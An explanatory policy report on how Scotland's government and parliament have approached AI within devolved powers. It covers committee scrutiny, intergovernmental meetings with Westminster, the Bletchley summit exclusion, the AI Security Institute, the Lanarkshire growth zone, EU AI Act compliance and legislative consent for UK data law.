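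The committee's convener, Daniel Johnson of Labour, sent its findings to Lochhead on 6 January 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Scottish economy*, Johnson (2026) reported the committee's view that "the biggest risk is inaction". This judgement was about the economy, and the choice of witnesses probably influenced it. Most of the ten witnesses came from technology companies or advised on business and communications, and none represented a trade union. The committee acknowledged that it had heard no specific evidence on AI's environmental impact.

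Several witnesses described successful public sector trials that had not spread. NHS Highland had used AI in bowel examinations that were less invasive and detected disease earlier, but the wider rollout had stalled. Peter Proud, of the software company Forrit, blamed the structure of the health service, in which the Scottish Government holds the money but each of the 14 regional health boards has to agree to a change. Other witnesses blamed a fear of public criticism if something went wrong. Seth Finegan, of the technology company Informed Solutions, told MSPs that its work with the public body NatureScot had raised productivity by up to 50%, though this was the supplier's own figure.

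Witnesses also wanted public bodies to link their data, and pointed to Estonia, where public bodies can draw on a single layer of information about each citizen. Proud and another witness called the current £1 million in grants "nothing". Proud said a linked data system would take several years to build, which is difficult with single-year budgets.

Private companies had also been slow to adopt AI. In a December 2024 survey, only 17.6% of Scottish businesses reported using it, and large businesses were nearly twice as likely to use it as small and medium-sized ones.

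Lochhead (2026), by then the business minister, answered the committee point by point on 23 March, the day the government published its strategy. The table compares some of the committee's requests with the replies.

| What the committee wanted | What the minister replied |
|---|---|
| A choice between helping businesses adapt to AI and becoming a global centre for it | The strategy aims for "responsible and inclusive growth" across all sectors |
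| A requirement for organisations to show how they follow an ethical framework | A framework for public bodies by 2026, which other sectors will be encouraged to use |
| A regular review of the strategy | Progress reports at the end of three phases, in 2027, 2029 and 2031 |
| Funding over several years | A business case for the AI Scotland programme by March 2027, which should consider this |
| Expansion of successful trials, especially in the NHS | Existing plans for public services already cover this |
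| Better data infrastructure | A more coordinated approach with councils by 2028 |
| Faster adoption by businesses | A new adoption programme, a leadership academy and a panel on future jobs |

On ethics, the committee wanted organisations to have to show that they followed the framework, but Lochhead's reply offered private companies only guidance. The planned reviews are also less frequent than the annual ones that Mark Schaffer, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, had suggested to MSPs.

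The committee had also asked how the government itself used AI. Lochhead gave the example of ScotRedact, a tool that finds personal information in documents so that staff can remove it more quickly. A person makes the final decision.

Holyrood could do least to protect the creative industries. Kayla-Megan Burns, of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra, warned that AI-generated content could put up to 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. Witnesses suggested searchable registries of training data, a licensing system for independent artists and a fund, paid for by AI companies, to compensate people whose work was used without consent. The committee accepted that many of these measures were outside the Scottish Government's influence, and Lochhead noted in reply that copyright is reserved.

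### Research for MSPs

SPICe published a briefing on AI in healthcare in June 2024 and a series of blog posts on AI that year. Its 2026 briefing on devolution, by McKay, explains reserved powers in general.

Scotland's Futures Forum, the Parliament's think tank, has looked at what MSPs could do about AI. It held a seminar called *Artificial Intelligence and Accountability* at the Parliament in June 2022, and around the same time published Scarff's review of the work of 12 parliaments. Scarff, a doctoral researcher in law on an internship with the Forum, chose mainly English-speaking countries with similar parliamentary systems.

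Scarff wrote that a parliament's main options are to legislate, scrutinise the government and debate. Research and debates on AI were common, but few parliaments had proposed bans on particular uses of it or set up a dedicated committee, as the House of Lords did in 2017. Finland's parliament has a permanent Committee for the Future, which examines new technologies including AI. Scarff concluded that Holyrood had made some progress but that there was "much more to be done", and urged MSPs to move from discussion to action.

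## What has the Scottish Government sought from London and abroad?

Scottish ministers cannot change reserved law on AI, so they have tried to persuade UK ministers to change it. They have asked for a say in UK decisions and for UK rules that would help Scottish companies sell to the EU.

### The request for a four nations summit

Richard Lochhead wrote to Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, in April 2023, two weeks after her department published its plan for regulating AI. In June he wrote to Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave. In that second letter, *Artificial intelligence* (Lochhead, 2023), he asked for a summit of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments on the risks and benefits of AI.

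Lochhead had first called for the summit in the Holyrood debate of 1 June. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner backed the idea the next day in *Commissioner supports call for four nations summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The Herald reported that Lochhead wanted the meeting held in Edinburgh before the global AI summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was planning for the autumn. The devolved governments could then have influenced the UK's position before it negotiated with other countries. UK ministers rejected the request.

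### Exclusion from Bletchley Park

Sunak's AI Safety Summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Scottish Government and the other devolved governments asked for places but did not get them, according to FutureScot's *Innovation minister laments Scotland's exclusion from AI Safety Summit*. The expected guests included the US, China, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and two British research bodies, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

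Foreign affairs are reserved, so UK ministers were entitled to represent the whole UK. They could legally have included Scottish ministers, because the Scotland Act allows the Scottish Government to assist UK ministers in international relations. Research institutes also had places at the summit, so attendance was not limited to national governments.

Lochhead said he was disappointed and criticised the summit's apparently narrow focus on "doomsday scenarios" and the long-term threat from frontier AI (the most advanced models). He wanted more attention to misinformation, cybersecurity and the benefits of AI. His stronger argument for a Scottish seat, quoted in The Herald, was that UK policy on AI would affect many devolved areas and probably "force implementation onto Scottish agencies". For instance, if UK law required hospitals to report AI failures, Scottish health boards would have to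 do the reporting.

The UK technology department did not respond to The Herald's requests for comment. Donelan had met Lochhead to discuss the exclusion and promised to engage closely with the Scottish Government in future. Lochhead welcomed the promise and said, "I hope this happens." He mentioned no dates or regular meetings when he described it.

A week after the summit, the SNP MP Richard Thomson told the House of Commons that its joint statement, the Bletchley declaration, was "useful as a starting point" and that continuing engagement was what would count (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Richard Thomson and Michelle Donelan*, 2023).

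The exclusion does not seem to have become a formal dispute between the governments. *Intergovernmental activity update Q4 2025*, a SPICe briefing (Bosse, 2026), says that the annual report on their relations for 2023/24 mentions no formal disputes.

### Ministerial meetings since 2024

Relations improved after Labour won the July 2024 UK general election. Lochhead wrote in February 2025 that officials had found the UK's business and trade department more constructive to work with, though there was still progress to make.

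SPICe's updates list 37 formal ministerial meetings between October 2024 and June 2026 under the system that the four governments set up in 2022. According to SPICe's summaries, ministers discussed AI by name at one of these meetings and the use of technology in public services at two others. Ministers also discussed AI at the Council of the Nations and Regions, a separate body that brings the devolved leaders together with the Prime Minister and English mayors.

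| Date | Meeting | Subject discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Interministerial Standing Committee | Technology in public sector reform |
| 23 May 2025 | Council of the Nations and Regions | AI in public services and economic growth |
| 13 November 2025 | Interministerial Group for Education | AI in schools |
| 11 December 2025 | Interministerial Group for Justice | Technology in justice systems |

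The February meeting came six weeks after the UK Government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand the AI industry and the use of AI in public services. Kate Forbes, then deputy first minister, gave examples of digital innovation in Scottish public services and proposed that the governments consider "joint working arrangements" on the subject, according to *Intergovernmental activity update Q1 2025* (Sim, 2025).

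Before the May meeting, Swinney told two Holyrood committees that he would emphasise the opportunities AI offered Scotland and ask for close engagement on the UK Government's proposed AI bill. *Intergovernmental activity update Q2 2025* (Sim, 2025) also quotes the letter he wrote after the meeting, and that letter is the source for the subject in the table. The UK Government did not publish a communiqué.

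Education and justice are devolved, so ministers at those meetings could compare experiences without needing one another's permission. Scotland does need London's cooperation on AI regulation, but SPICe's summaries do not list it as a subject of any meeting.

For long periods, AI was also missing from the listed subjects of intergovernmental meetings. *Intergovernmental activity update Q4 2024* (Aitken, 2025) lists four meetings, none of them about AI. *Intergovernmental activity update Q3 2025* (Bosse, 2025) lists only one, about tourism. *Intergovernmental activity update Q1 and Q2 2026* (Bosse, 2026) lists 12 ministerial meetings, but AI is not among their subjects.

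These summaries are brief and leave out most contact between officials, so the governments may have discussed AI more often than the summaries show. But none of the groups that met specialises in technology, so AI could easily come up only as part of another subject.

### The AI Security Institute

The UK Government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement he made as technology secretary, Kyle (2025) said the Institute studies serious risks with security implications. These include the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute works with AI companies to test their models, and with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle also cited a warning that risks could come from the models themselves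 as well as from people who misuse them.

Much of this work is in reserved areas, particularly national security and relations with other countries. The Institute has agreements with its counterparts in the US and Singapore and coordinates an international network on AI testing, according to a UK Government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Institute's work on crime is closer to Scotland's own responsibilities, because Holyrood makes most Scottish criminal law, and Scottish police and prosecutors handle most cases of fraud and child abuse. But the Institute's criminal misuse team works jointly with the Home Office, which oversees policing in England and Wales. Scottish ministers therefore have a practical reason to seek their own arrangement, so that Police Scotland can use the team's findings.

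Kyle's description of the Institute included fraud and child abuse, which are immediate problems, so it partly answers Lochhead's complaint that the UK was too concerned with long-term threats. Kyle also said that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination.

The regulation chapter of the Scottish Government's 2026 AI strategy does not mention the Institute. The strategy's case study on AI safety comes from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which has a data science and AI hub at the University of Strathclyde. The laboratory has developed a framework for documenting an AI system's risks and measuring its trustworthiness during development.

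### Cooperation in Lanarkshire

The governments have found it easier to cooperate on investment. The AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed AI Growth Zones, where the UK Government helps developers build data centres faster. Lanarkshire, near Glasgow, now has one. Steel reports that the £8.2 billion project should create over 3,400 jobs, and that construction has begun and should finish in early 2030.

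Neither government can deliver the zone alone, because planning is devolved and the electricity grid is reserved. In its AI strategy, the Scottish Government promised to work with the UK Government on the zone's "effective delivery" and to explore setting up an AI accelerator linked to the zone. Scottish ministers are also working with the UK Government's Connections Accelerator Service to connect projects to the grid sooner.

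Steel presents the zone as part of Scotland's attempt to make up for its limited regulatory powers. The zone may well bring jobs and computing capacity, but hosting a data centre gives Scottish ministers no control over the models that run in it.

Edinburgh will also host a new national supercomputer, for which the UK Government confirmed £750 million in June 2025. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Public Sector AI Task Force Meeting June 2025* (2025) describes it as the only one of its kind in the UK and one of a handful in the world.

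### The request for a UK law

Labour promised an AI bill in 2024, but when the Scottish strategy appeared in March 2026, the Scottish Government still described the UK's approach as non-statutory, with no dedicated AI law.

The strategy commits Scottish ministers to pressing for a UK approach that puts the OECD's five AI principles "on a statutory footing". The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency; security and safety; and accountability. They are not legally binding, but a UK Act could require regulators to take them into account, for example when the Financial Conduct Authority writes guidance on AI in lending.

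This would not be a radical change, since the UK Government's own plan of March 2023 anticipated a legal duty on regulators to have regard to a similar set of principles. The strategy is also inconsistent about how far the UK should go. Its list of actions calls for a statutory footing, but an earlier passage suggests that a reference to the principles in UK guidance would also help.

The Scottish Government has also asked for UK regulation that helps Scottish businesses reach European markets. It argues that a company from a non-statutory system bears "the heavier burden of compliance" when it deals with a statutory one, because it has to "prove rather than state" that it follows the rules.

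This is mostly wrong as a description of EU law. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to some foreign companies whose systems produce results that people use in the EU.

Gigged.AI, a Glasgow company featured in one of the strategy's case studies, uses algorithms to score contractors and match them to projects. The EU Act treats AI for recruitment as high-risk, so if the company offered this service in the EU, it would probably need technical documentation, a system for managing risks and a conformity assessment, which is a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. A German competitor would need the same. For most recruitment tools, both companies would carry out the assessment themselves.

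The Act places an extra duty on non-EU providers of high-risk systems, which must appoint a representative in the EU. A new UK law would not remove this duty, because it depends on where the company is established.

The argument makes more sense as a point about cost. If UK law required the same documents as EU law, a Scottish company would already have most of them when it began to export. But companies with no EU customers would have to produce them too. Exporters could save more if the EU agreed to accept assessments by British testing bodies, but only the UK Government can negotiate such an agreement.

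Putting the OECD principles into UK law would help exporters less, because a company could meet a general duty of transparency and still lack the technical documentation that the EU requires.

### Consent to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 shows how little say Holyrood may have over a UK law that affects AI. The Scottish Government's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2024) recommended that MSPs consent to these parts of the bill:

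| Clauses | What they do | Why the Scottish Government sought consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11, 13 and 18–26 | Allow regulations requiring businesses to share customer data with other providers at the customer's request | Data transfers between businesses are devolved |
| 45(3) | Lets public bodies share data with identity-checking services despite other legal restrictions | It overrides restrictions in Scottish law |
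| 48 | Makes it a crime for data from Revenue Scotland, the devolved tax authority, to be passed on without permission | Revenue Scotland's work is devolved |
| 121 | Extends data sharing between public bodies to improve services for businesses and charities | It widens a power of Scottish ministers |

The governments disagreed only about clause 45(3), which UK ministers considered reserved. Scottish ministers thought it needed consent because public bodies could use it to disregard confidentiality rules made by Holyrood. They still recommended consent because the clause did not oblige any public body to share data.

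MSPs had already consented to similar provisions in May 2024, in a bill that fell when the UK general election was called. The Scottish Parliament's Economy and Fair Work Committee therefore took no further evidence before recommending consent in its *Report on the Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. MSPs consented on 1 April 2025, according to the Parliament's minutes. The motion referred to clause 123 instead of 121, probably because amendments had changed the numbering.

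Part 5 of the bill, which matters most for AI, was not on the list. It changed data protection law, including the rules on automated decisions, and data protection is reserved. MSPs therefore voted on account switching and identity checks but had no formal say over when a computer can make an important decision about someone.

This also limited the Scottish Government's policy of keeping close to EU law. In its memorandum, the Scottish Government acknowledged that the bill changed the UK's version of the EU's data protection regulation, but it assessed only the clauses that needed consent.

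Scottish ministers were less accommodating over the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill, which affects the safety rules for products that contain AI. Sim reports that they recommended against consent in March 2025 but had changed their recommendation by the end of May. Their initial opposition may have helped them secure a provision in the final Act that makes some regulations subject to their consent.

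### International work

Because foreign affairs are reserved, Scottish ministers cannot sign an AI treaty, but they can talk to other governments and carry out international obligations in devolved areas. They can also adopt voluntary standards. Both the 2021 and 2026 AI strategies use the OECD principles as a guide, although the UK, not Scotland, is the OECD member. Using them required no agreement with the OECD and gives it no power to hold Scotland to them.

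The Scottish Government's other international plans are mostly ambitions. One of the strategy's intended outcomes for 2031 is that Scotland will be "working with other nations to assess and influence regulation". The regulation chapter does not name a partner country, an agreement or the rules Scotland hopes to influence.

Scotland can raise EU matters with UK ministers through a group on UK-EU relations. The group met in January 2026 to discuss the devolved governments' priorities, among other subjects, though Bosse's summary does not mention AI. Swinney complained in May 2025 that the UK Government had not involved the devolved governments enough in its negotiations with the EU.

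The Scottish AI Alliance worked for several years with the Edinburgh charity Children's Parliament and the Alan Turing Institute to explore how children use AI and what they think of its risks and possibilities. The Alliance says the project published a teaching pack on AI and children's human rights in June 2025.

All three partners are British, but the project draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Holyrood brought the convention into Scots law in 2024, after amending the bill that the Supreme Court had ruled against. Public bodies must now respect those rights when they act under Scottish legislation, including when they use AI in decisions about children.
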